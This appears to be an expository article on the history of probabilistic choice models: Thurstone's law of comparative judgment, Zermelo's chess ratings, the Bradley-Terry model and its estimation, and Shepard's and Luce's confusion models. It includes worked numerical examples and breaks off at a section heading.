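# Luce's choice axiom and the origin of value-based models of choice probability

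## Choice probabilities and the problem of measuring value

Luce's choice axiom is a condition on the probabilities with which a person chooses among options. The American psychologist R. Duncan Luce published it in 1959 and proved that, when the condition holds, each option can be assigned a positive number, its value, such that the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of all the available options. Psychologists and economists adopted the rule, and since 2017 researchers have also used it to train AI systems on human judgements.

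Suppose a woman takes one drink each morning from an office kitchen that stocks coffee, tea and orange juice. Over 100 mornings, she takes coffee 60 times, tea 20 times and juice 20 times. The set of options available to her on one occasion is a *menu*, in this case {coffee, tea, juice}. The probability that she takes a given option from a given menu is a *choice probability*. From the counts, we can estimate hers at about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each choice probability is specific to a menu, so if the juice runs out and her menu is {coffee, tea}, her probability of taking coffee is a separate number that we cannot determine from these counts alone.

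A ranking cannot describe such behaviour. If she ranked coffee first and always acted on the ranking, she would take coffee every morning, but she chose something else on 40 of the 100 mornings. A tie cannot explain the pattern either, because indifference among the three drinks is as compatible with counts of 20, 60 and 20 as with her 60, 20 and 20.

People vary their answers even when little else has changed, so day-to-day changes in taste do not fully explain the variation. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) had eight Harvard undergraduates choose between gambles. Each student saw each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with irrelevant gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The first student chose a 7/24 chance of $5.00 over an 8/24 chance of $4.75 15 times and made the opposite choice 5 times. Strzalecki (2025) reports in *Stochastic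 Choice Theory* that reversals remain substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) repeated a question several times in a row and told people beforehand that they would do so, and a large majority still varied their answers.

Some people like to randomize when offered the means, but deliberate randomization does not seem to be the main source of ordinary inconsistency in choice. Some economists have concluded that people randomize on purpose, and *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation in three experiments with lotteries. The first experiment estimated each participant's utilities from 20 pairs of lotteries and then examined choices between 37 other pairs. Participants contradicted themselves more often when the two lotteries had similar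 estimated utilities. They could also ask for a random mixture of the two lotteries, but the mixtures they asked for did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In the third experiment, when a coin flip cost money, participants took it only 4.5% of the time.

The finding about close pairs matters most for measurement, because if people waver more between options they value almost equally, the amount of wavering indicates how far apart the options are in value. Tversky defined a person as preferring x to y if she chooses x more than half the time. That definition recovers an order from inconsistent choices, but it does not distinguish a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.95. A theory of choice probabilities is meant to use that difference.

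### Individual and population probabilities

"The probability of choosing coffee is 0.75" can describe how often one person chooses coffee over repeated occasions, or what fraction of a population chooses it. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, call these individual and population probabilities. Luce's theory is about individuals, but much of the later data consists of single choices by many different people, and the two kinds of probability can differ greatly.

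The psychologist Richard Morey gives an example in the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging*. A café owner with 20 regular customers counts their orders over 30 working days and finds 300 coffees and 300 teas. She concludes that her customers have no preference and takes coffee off the menu, then loses half her business because half of her customers drank only coffee. The probability of 0.5 was correct for the population but did not describe any individual customer.

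A single day's choices cannot show whether individuals choose at random. Suppose 75% of a population take coffee on Monday. Everyone may have an individual probability of 0.75, or three-quarters of them may always take coffee and the rest never do. Tracking the same people on Tuesday can distinguish the two cases. If everyone has probability 0.75 and chooses afresh each day, about 37.5% of people will switch drinks between the two days (0.75 × 0.25, counted in both directions), whereas in a population of fixed types nobody will. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) sets out the general version of this argument for people who take up or decline a treatment. Two periods are enough to test whether individuals' choices are random at all, and long records of each person reveal how individual probabilities vary across the population. Both conclusions assume that each person's probabilities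 stay stable and that one choice does not influence the next.

Averaging can also destroy a regularity that every individual obeys. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober illustrate this with a version of Condorcet's voting paradox, which goes back to 1785. Take three people with fixed rankings:

- Ann ranks coffee over tea over juice.
- Ben ranks tea over juice over coffee.
- Cat ranks juice over coffee over tea.

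Each of the three people has a consistent ranking. Yet if we draw one of them at random, the probability of choosing coffee over tea is 2/3, tea over juice 2/3, and coffee over juice only 1/3. A majority therefore prefers coffee to tea, a majority prefers tea to juice, and a majority prefers juice to coffee. These probabilities would hardly change if each person departed from their ranking at most one time in a hundred. Luce's axiom can similarly hold for each person but fail for the group's combined choice probabilities.

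Some conditions that hold for every person do also hold for the population average. One is *regularity*, which requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already on it. McCausland and colleagues point out that regularity consists of linear inequalities, and a weighted average of probabilities that all satisfy a linear inequality satisfies it too. A population that violates regularity must therefore contain at least one person who does. Luce's axiom is not of this form, so a population can violate it even if every person in it satisfies it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) similarly notes that when economists treat a pooled sample as one representative person, that imaginary person may look irrational merely because real people's tastes differ.

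It therefore seems best to study individuals, but participants who are questioned repeatedly learn, remember and tire, so the twentieth choice from a menu may not follow the same probabilities as the first. McCausland and his co-authors avoided this problem by asking each participant about only one menu from each domain. Their 32 domains, among them fine art, travel itineraries and pizza toppings, each contained five objects, which form 26 menus of two or more. Forty people chose from each menu. This design makes it plausible that the choices are independent of one another, but it measures only population probabilities. Luce (1997), in *Several Unresolved Conceptual Problems of Mathematical Psychology*, complained of a similar problem in research on learning, where averaging over time wipes out the phenomenon under study and averaging over subjects runs into profound individual differences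 that nobody understands well.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

Theories of choice probability often use odds to compare two options. If a person chooses coffee over tea with probability p, the odds of coffee over tea are p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.75 gives 0.75 / 0.25, or odds of 3 to 1, meaning the person chooses coffee three times as often as tea. On a larger menu, the odds between two options are the ratio of their choice probabilities. The woman in the office kitchen, where juice is also on the menu, chooses coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.2, so her odds are again 3 to 1. Luce's axiom implies that these odds would stay the same if the juice were removed, but we would have to observe her choices to know whether they do.

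Odds run from zero to infinity, with even odds at 1, but they are not symmetric around that point. For example, 3 to 1 in favour is 3, and 3 to 1 against is 1/3. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the *log-odds*, is symmetric around 0. It is 1.10 for 3 to 1 in favour, −1.10 for 3 to 1 against, and 0 for even odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
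| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.964 | 27 to 1 | 3.30 |

The odds in each row after the first are three times those in the row above, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. The increase in probability varies, with the step up from even odds adding 25 percentage points, the next adding 15, and the one after that about 6.

The *logistic function* reverses the calculation and turns log-odds x back into a probability:

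p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With x = 1.10, e^(−x) is about 1/3, so p is about 1 / (4/3), or 0.75. Plotted against x, the function is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at x = 0 and flattens towards 0 and 1 at the ends. Because it turns any number, positive or negative, into a probability, it is a convenient way to convert the difference between two options' scores into the chance of choosing one over the other.

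### What a scale is, and how one proves that it exists

Before giving drinks scores, we need to know what the scores would mean. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed at the end. One member held that a numerical law of sensation was meaningless until someone defined what it means to add two sensations. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

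On an *ordinal scale* only the order of the numbers matters, so any increasing transformation is allowed. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals: if three minerals have hardness 1, 2 and 3, the numbers 1, 10 and 400 would serve as well. On an *interval scale*, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a *ratio scale* only the unit is arbitrary, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

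One has to prove which kind of scale a given procedure yields. *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, divides this work into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers at all, by showing that the observed relations among the objects have the same structure as certain relations among numbers. A *representation theorem* solves this problem by stating conditions on the observations under which suitable numbers exist. The second problem is to determine how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers, and a *uniqueness theorem* solves it.

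Mass is the standard example, and Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace its analysis to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and putting two objects in the same pan combines them. If these observations satisfy certain conditions (for instance, that the heavier-than relation is transitive), the objects can be assigned positive numbers that match their order and add when the objects are combined. This assignment is called a representation. If three objects have masses of 2, 3 and 5 kilograms, the first two together balance the third. Squaring the numbers gives 4, 9 and 25, which preserves the order but not the balance, since 4 + 9 is not 25. Converting to grams preserves both. Helmholtz showed that only multiplication by a positive constant always preserves both, so mass is a ratio scale.

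There is no equivalent of a pan balance for comparing the appeal of coffee and tea, and no obvious way of combining the two drinks so that their appeals add. Stevens thought measurement did not require addition, and he considered his loudness scale, built from people's direct judgements of loudness ratios, to be a ratio scale. Narens and Luce objected that he had not established this. In their view, a scale type has a precise meaning only within an explicit set of axioms about some empirical process, and people's willingness to report ratios does not supply those axioms.

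If someone always chooses the option with the highest utility, their choices reveal only the order of the utilities, because any increasing transformation of the utilities would lead to the same choices. Choice probabilities offer a way past this limit. *Probabilising the consumer* follows three attempts by economists to use them, in a line of work that began in the 1930s. The hope was that choice frequencies could measure utility as a pan balance measures weight.

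The question behind Luce's theorem is when one number per option can explain a person's choice probabilities, and what that number means. Describing choice among three drinks takes five independent probabilities, one for each of the three menus of two and two for the menu of three. Three values supply only two independent numbers, because only their ratios matter. With the five objects in each of McCausland's domains, four independent numbers would have to account for 49 probabilities. Most conceivable sets of probabilities will not fit, and a representation theorem has to specify which ones do. Even on menus of two, where the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 assigns each option a single score, people's choices can fail to fit. The student who took the $5.00 gamble 15 times out of 20 was one of eight whom Tversky had picked from 18 because they seemed likely to choose in circles. With the gambles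 labelled a to e, from the highest prize to the best chance of winning, this student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also e over a 85%. No set of scores, one per gamble, can reproduce this circle if the gamble with the higher score must be chosen more often than not.

If the numbers exist, their meaning depends on the uniqueness theorem. Bower (1960), in *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, explains Luce's version in terms of strength: a person chooses an option three times as strong as its rival three-quarters of the time, and the strengths are unique except for multiplication by a positive constant. The ratio of 3 to 1 therefore stays the same when the unit changes, but it is still a ratio inferred from choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that one can read such models "as if", giving the utilities no meaning beyond the choices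 they summarize. They favour a more literal reading, because people also make more errors when they compare lines of nearly equal length or lights of nearly equal brightness, where an observer can measure the true difference independently. There is no such measurement for coffee and tea, and choosing coffee three times as often as tea does not establish that a person enjoys it three times as much.

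## Scores from paired comparisons, 1927 to 1952

In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner set out to measure sensation by how finely people can tell two stimuli apart. He built on the physiologist Ernst Weber's finding that whether people notice that one weight is heavier than another depends on the ratio of the weights, not on the difference in grams. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone later restated this finding in terms of how often people judge correctly. Under Weber's law, all pairs of weights that people tell apart at a given success rate, such as 75%, have the same ratio. If people pick 103 grams as heavier than 100 grams 75% of the time, they also pick 206 grams over 200 grams 75% of the time.

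Fechner then treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation. If each step is 3% and the starting weight is 100 grams, sensation rises by one unit at 103 grams, another at 106.1 and another at 109.3. Equal ratios of weight correspond to equal steps in sensation, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight. Thurstone pointed out that this law does not involve errors. It relates sensation to physical magnitude and could hold for someone who never confused two stimuli. Errors come in only through the assumption that differences people notice equally often are equal in sensation.

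In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed how that assumption can fail. Suppose people's impressions of three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, vary from one look to the next, with standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If B is on average 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B, people will judge B better than A 71% of the time, and C better than B just as often. The second gap is 50% larger than the first, but people notice both equally often because their impressions of C vary more.

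### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Fechner's method also relied on a physical scale, so it could not measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, which no instrument measures. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed a method that needs only the proportion of times people judge one object to exceed another. He later called its unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value* and considered its independence from physical measurement its main characteristic.

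He supposed that each time a person inspects an object, it calls up some degree of the quality she is judging. He named this response the *discriminal process*. In the companion paper *Psychophysical Analysis*, he had explained that he wanted a term that implied nothing about the nature of the process. The response fluctuates, so an object that usually seems the better of two may sometimes seem the worse. On each occasion, the person picks whichever object calls up the higher response.

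Each object has a *scale value* S, which is its most common response, and a *discriminal dispersion* σ, which is the standard deviation of its responses. If the responses to each object follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, Thurstone's law gives the distance between two objects as

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments in favour of object 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve (0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%). The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two responses, and r is the correlation between them. r is positive if a generous mood raises the responses to both specimens, and negative if a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

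In this general form, the law has too many unknowns. If r can differ from pair to pair, every new proportion brings another unknown with it. Even with a single r for all pairs, four objects have seven unknowns and only six observed proportions. Five objects are the fewest that will do, with nine unknowns and ten proportions. Thurstone therefore described five cases that add assumptions step by step. In the simplest, *Case V*, the responses are uncorrelated and all the dispersions are equal. With the common dispersion as the unit of the scale, the law becomes

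S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

The factor 1.4142 is the square root of 2. Equivalently, the probability of choosing object 1 is Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. Two objects are 0.95 units apart if people choose one over the other 75% of the time. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, A and C must be 1.91 units apart, which gives the testable prediction that people should choose A over C 91% of the time.

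Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. He also suggested trying distributions other than the normal curve and comparing how far their predictions missed the observed proportions.

Thurstone stated the law for one observer who judges each pair many times. His Case II extends it to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He thought this extension safe unless prejudices for or against some feature of the objects split the group. The café regulars who each drank only coffee or only tea would have been such a group.

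### Zermelo's chess players

Two years after Thurstone's paper, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, best known for his work on set theory, arrived at a different formula while working on a different problem, how to rank chess players who had not all played the same number of games. He published it in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). The opening of the English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), explains that counting wins works well when all players meet equally often but fails completely when a tournament breaks off early. For example, six wins against weak opponents may be worth less than five against strong ones.

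Zermelo gave each player a positive number, a playing strength, and assumed that the probability that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, remarks that Zermelo asserted this formula without deriving it from anything more basic. Most of the paper deals with finding the strengths. Zermelo chose those that make the actual results of the tournament as probable as possible, a method now known as *maximum likelihood*, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. Its winner, the mathematician and former world champion Emanuel Lasker, wrote to Zermelo in appreciation.

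Few others noticed Zermelo's paper. The earliest citation of it that Glickman could find in the literature on paired comparisons dates from 1955. Arpad Elo's rating system is based on the same formula, but Elo did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of his paper. American chess players began using Elo's system in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation did so in the early 1970s.

### Bradley and Terry's taste tests

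The formula is usually named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station. Bradley's *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953) describes problems with asking tasters for numerical scores. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only part of it, and a wide difference in score between two samples can shrink when a third, better sample is added. Tasters also get tired. Asking them to choose between two samples avoids the scoring scale and keeps each tasting short.

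Bradley listed three assumptions behind the method:

- Each item has a positive "true rating".
- The outcomes of different comparisons are independent.
- The probability of rating one item above another is its rating divided by the sum of the two ratings.

In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) later credited Zermelo with proposing the model first and explained how he and Terry reached it. With only two items, a single probability describes the choice, and each item's probability of being chosen can serve as a measure of its worth. Bradley called the step to more than two items a "heuristic extension" of that case. He and Terry assumed that each item would have the same worth in every pair.

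The 1952 paper included an example with roast pork from hogs on three diets. Two judges compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in only 1 of the 10 comparisons that involved it, and each of the other diets in 7 of 10. The second judge preferred the first, second and third diets 7, 5 and 3 times. When Bradley and Terry pooled the two judges, the totals were 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, which is close to no preference. Separate ratings for each judge showed that the diets mattered, but that the judges disagreed about which were better.

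### The ratio form, the logistic form and the product rule

With v for value, the *Bradley-Terry model* is

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

This is the ratio form, in which the unit of value is arbitrary. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, scales the values so that their geometric mean is 1. Each value is then the odds of beating an average opponent, whose value is 1.

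The other form uses *utility*, u, which is the natural logarithm of value, so that v = exp(u). Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by v(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + v(B)/v(A)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability of choosing one item over another is the logistic function of the difference in their utilities, so that difference is the log-odds of the choice. Utilities can be negative, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

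In this form the model closely resembles Thurstone's Case V. Both turn the difference between two scores into a probability, but Case V uses the normal curve and the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic. In 1953 Bradley, following a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher, noted that replacing the normal density in Thurstone's model with the logistic density, which has a similar bell shape, produces exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The logarithm of an item's rating then corresponds to Thurstone's scale value. The two models usually give very similar results. In the earlier example, Case V predicts 91% for A over C, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 90%.

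The figure of 90% follows from a simple property of odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B are v(A) / v(B), because the denominators of the two probabilities cancel. The odds of A over C are therefore

v(A)/v(C) = v(A)/v(B) × v(B)/v(C)

or in words, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. This is the *product rule*. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite over B, and B a 3 to 1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9 to 1 favourite over C, which is a probability of 0.9. In utilities the rule is plain addition, 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20.

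The converse also holds if every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the product rule holds for every three items. We can choose any item R as a reference and define the value of each item as its odds over R, with v(R) = 1. By the product rule, the odds of A over B are the odds of A over R times the odds of R over B, which is v(A) / v(B). So the Bradley-Terry model requires only that the probabilities on menus of two satisfy the product rule. The student in Tversky's experiment who chose in a circle violated this rule. The odds along the chain from a to e multiply to about 385 to 1 in favour of a, yet the student usually chose e over a.

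*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits the statistician I. J. Good with deriving the model from the product rule in 1955. It also describes Thomas Jech's 1983 argument for the rule. Suppose two teams, A and C, never meet, and each plays B once. Jech counts a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, counts a win for C if both results go the other way, and otherwise reserves judgment. If A beats B with probability 0.75, and B beats C with probability 0.75, the first outcome has probability 0.5625 and the second 0.0625, so the odds are again 9 to 1. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth consider "a little bold". His argument shows that the rule is a natural way to combine indirect evidence, but if A and C did meet, the odds could be different, for instance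 because one team's style happens to suit the other.

### Estimating values from a record of choices

Observed counts almost never satisfy the product rule exactly, even if the underlying probabilities do, so fitting the model means finding the values that best account for the whole record. Take an invented example. A colleague of the woman in the office kitchen finds only two of the three drinks on offer each morning, and over 40 mornings makes these choices:

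| Menu | Mornings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea | 15 | coffee 11, tea 4 |
| Tea, juice | 15 | tea 11, juice 4 |
| Coffee, juice | 10 | coffee 7, juice 3 |

For any proposed values, the model gives a probability for each of the 40 choices. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the 40 probabilities. This product, considered as a function of the values, is the *likelihood*. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

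log L = Σ w(i,j) × [log v(i) − log(v(i) + v(j))]

where w(i,j) is the number of times the person chose i over j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of items. Setting the derivative with respect to each v(i) to zero gives a condition with a simple meaning:

W(i) = Σ n(i,j) × v(i) / (v(i) + v(j))

W(i) is the total number of times she chose item i, n(i,j) is the number of times she faced the menu {i, j}, and the sum runs over the other items j. At the best-fitting values, each item's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts. These values depend on her choices only through the totals, which here are 18 for coffee, 15 for tea and 7 for juice.

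Since v(i) appears on both sides of the predicted count, there is generally no direct formula for the solution. Zermelo's method, which Bradley and Terry also used, starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the update

new v(i) = W(i) / Σ [n(i,j) / (v(i) + v(j))]

The calculation starts with all three values at 1. Coffee's new value is 18 / (15/2 + 10/2) = 1.44, tea's is 15 / (15/2 + 15/2) = 1, and juice's is 7 / (10/2 + 15/2) = 0.56. Only the ratios between the values matter, so the table divides each row by juice's value.

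| Round | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 1.79 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 1.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.92 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 1 |

With values of 4, 2 and 1, the model predicts that she takes coffee over tea on 10 of 15 mornings and coffee over juice on 8 of 10. She actually took coffee on 11 and 7 of those mornings, so each prediction is off by one, but their total of 18 is correct. With juice at 0, the corresponding utilities are 1.39 for coffee and 0.69 for tea.

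Finite values exist only if the wins link all the items. If she had chosen coffee on all 25 mornings when it was available, a higher value for coffee would always make the record more probable, so the estimate would grow without limit. The exact condition, which L. R. Ford stated in 1957, is that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. The best set of values is then unique, up to a common multiplier. The drinks record meets this condition because coffee beat tea, tea beat juice and juice beat coffee, so a chain of wins leads from every drink to every other. Zermelo had already gone further, showing how to split an unlinked tournament into linked parts, each with its own solution.

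A common remedy for missing links is to add prior information. Newman suggests assuming, before any games, that a player's probability of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An unbeaten player then receives a high but finite value. However, the estimate for such a player depends partly on the assumption, especially when there are few games.

Zermelo's update is reliable but can be slow. In the drinks example, the remaining error in coffee's value roughly halves with each round. Newman rearranged the same condition into a different update:

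new v(i) = Σ [w(i,j) × v(j) / (v(i) + v(j))] / Σ [w(j,i) / (v(i) + v(j))]

Applying this update to one drink at a time brings coffee to 3.99 times the value of juice in three rounds. In Newman's tests on real and simulated data, the method was sometimes over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's. It may fail to converge if all values are updated at once and the items can almost be split into two groups, with each item compared only with items in the other group.

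Current research concerns records with thousands of items, most of which are never compared with each other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for cases where the number of items, n, grows with the amount of data. If the pairs are chosen at random, maximum likelihood can recover all the values accurately even when the share of pairs compared is only of the order of log(n) / n. With 1,000 items, each needs to be compared with only a modest multiple of seven others. This is about as sparse as the comparisons can be without leaving some items unconnected. Statisticians can also attach confidence intervals to individual values, but they still lack a general theory for very uneven patterns of comparison, which are common in real data.

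### A model for menus of two

Fitting the model does not show that it describes the people who made the choices. Bradley tested it against a looser model that gives every pair its own probability, using 372 choices from a taste test of four variations of a product. The measure of misfit was 2.02, close to the average of about 2 that chance alone would produce if the model were correct. The tasters had never compared the third and fourth variations, but the fitted ratings of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that they would choose the third about 62% of the time. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well. When it failed, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and tasters may have judged those pairs by that characteristic.

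The formula was therefore 30 years old, and in regular use, when Luce published his axiom in 1959. Zermelo had asserted it for chess games, and Bradley and Terry had adopted it as a workable statistical model for taste tests. Neither paper offered a theory of how people choose from larger menus, and the probabilities for pairs do not determine those choices. Suppose the colleague who values coffee, tea and juice at 4, 2 and 1 is offered all three. If she chooses each drink in proportion to its value, she takes coffee with probability 4/7, or 57%. But she might instead compare two drinks picked at random and then compare the winner with the third, using the same pair probabilities each time. She would then take coffee 59% of the time, tea 28% and juice 13%. The two procedures give the same probabilities on every menu of two, so no number of paired comparisons could distinguish them.

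## Shepard's model of confusion between stimuli, 1957 and after

Two years before Luce published his axiom, the American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a similar ratio for choices among several responses. His model describes mistakes rather than preferences, in experiments where a person learns a separate response to each of several stimuli. For example, she sees a light, medium or dark grey card and has to press the key that belongs to it.

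The experimenter shows every card many times in random order and counts the responses in a *confusion matrix*, which has a row for each stimulus and a column for each response. Correct responses lie on the diagonal. Every other cell counts one kind of mistake, such as pressing the medium key for the light card. The menu of keys stays the same throughout, but the choice probabilities differ from row to row.

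### Three assumptions about mistakes

Shepard (1957), in *Stimulus and Response Generalization*, set out a model that he had begun in his doctoral dissertation at Yale and revised at the US Naval Research Laboratory. It rests on three assumptions:

- People confuse stimuli and confuse responses independently of each other.
- The probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them.
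- The probability of confusing two responses decays exponentially with the psychological distance between those responses.

*Psychological distance* is how far apart two stimuli seem to a person, which may differ from the distance a physical instrument measures. If the tendency to confuse two stimuli decays exponentially with psychological distance, each extra unit of distance multiplies it by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

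If the keys are easy to tell apart, only confusion between stimuli matters. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities in each row add up to 1:

P(response j given stimulus i) = e^(−d(i,j)) / Σ e^(−d(i,k))

Here d(i,j) is the distance between stimuli i and j, and the sum runs over every stimulus k, including i itself. Suppose the medium card is 1 unit from each of the others, and the light and dark cards are 2 units apart. When the light card appears, the distances are 0, 1 and 2, so the three keys have strengths of 1, 0.368 and 0.135. These add up to 1.503, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The whole matrix is:

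| Card shown | Light key | Medium key | Dark key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Dark | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

She makes the most mistakes on the medium card because it has a close neighbour on both sides. For the same reason, the matrix is not symmetric, even though the distances are. She takes the light card for the medium one 24% of the time, but the medium card for the light one 21% of the time.

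Confusion between responses adds a second stage. Suppose her finger slips to each neighbouring key 5% of the time, whichever card she thinks she has seen. She can now press the medium key for the light card in three ways: by recognising the card and slipping, by mistaking it for the medium card and not slipping, or by mistaking it for the dark card and slipping. Because the two kinds of confusion are independent, the probability that she presses it is 0.67 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.05, or about 0.26.

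### From errors back to distances

An experimenter has the errors and wants the distances. If the keys are easy to tell apart, the similarity of two stimuli, s(i,j) = e^(−d(i,j)), follows from four cells of the matrix:

s(i,j) = √[ P(j given i) × P(i given j) / (P(i given i) × P(j given j)) ]

The totals that divide each row cancel out. For the light and medium cards, the unrounded probabilities give a similarity of 0.368, whose negative logarithm is 1, the distance we started with.

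Shepard then represented the stimuli as points in a space with few dimensions, choosing the arrangement that best accounts for all the errors, a technique called *multidimensional scaling*. The three grey cards fit on a line because the light and dark cards are each 1 unit from the middle card and 2 units from each other. If the light and dark cards were only 1.5 units apart, the three points would form a triangle, and the experimenter would need a second dimension, perhaps because one card had a bluish tint. If they were 3 units apart, no arrangement would work, since the direct route between two points cannot be longer than a detour through a third.

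In 1958 Shepard tested the model on people who were still learning which response went with which stimulus. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, reports that these experiments supported the exponential curve. In another 1958 paper, Shepard derived the curve from a model of memory traces. The derivation predicted an exponential curve if people received constant feedback, but a Gaussian one, shaped like one side of the normal curve, if they received it only rarely.

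### Luce's similarity choice model

A person may also favour a key for reasons unrelated to the card in front of her, for instance because a wrong press of that key costs her less. In 1963 Luce published a formula, now known as the *similarity choice model*, that separates such habits from perception:

P(response j given stimulus i) = b(j) s(i,j) / Σ b(k) s(i,k)

The model multiplies the similarity s(i,j) between two stimuli by a *response bias* b(j), which depends only on the response. If the woman with the grey cards has a bias of 3 towards the dark key and 1 towards each of the others, the strengths of the three responses to the light card become 1, 0.368 and 3 × 0.135 = 0.406. She now presses the dark key 23% of the time instead of 9%, although the cards look no more alike to her. The biases cancel in the formula for recovering similarity, so an experimenter can still calculate how similar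 the cards are for her.

Much of this was already in Shepard's paper. Nosofsky calls it the original formulation of the choice model and credits it with the idea that similarity falls with distance in a psychological space. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), the British psychologist Diana Kornbrot notes that Shepard also gave the formula for estimating the ratio of two biases from the errors.

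Luce placed conditions on the similarities s(i,j) instead of starting with a space. Similarity is the same in both directions, every stimulus has a similarity of 1 to itself, and s(i,k) is never less than s(i,j) × s(j,k). If we define distance as the negative logarithm of similarity, these become the ordinary rules for distances, and the last becomes the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's model.

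Nosofsky extended the model from naming individual stimuli to sorting them into categories. *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations* (Nosofsky, 1988) summarises the approach, in which people store the individual examples they have met and classify a new item by its total similarity to the stored examples of each category. Suppose someone has seen two examples of one category, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and one example of another, at position 3. A new item at 1.5 has a similarity of 0.22 + 0.61 = 0.83 to the first category and 0.22 to the second, so she assigns it to the first with probability 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.22), or 79%.

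In this approach, attending to a dimension stretches the distances along it. If those distances double, the probability in the example rises to 89%. In 1986 Nosofsky used people's errors in naming stimuli to place the stimuli in a psychological space, then used the same positions to predict how people would sort them in four different category tasks. This tests the model more strictly than fitting one matrix does, because the distances come from a different task, although the attention given to each dimension may still vary.

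### The dispute over eight tones

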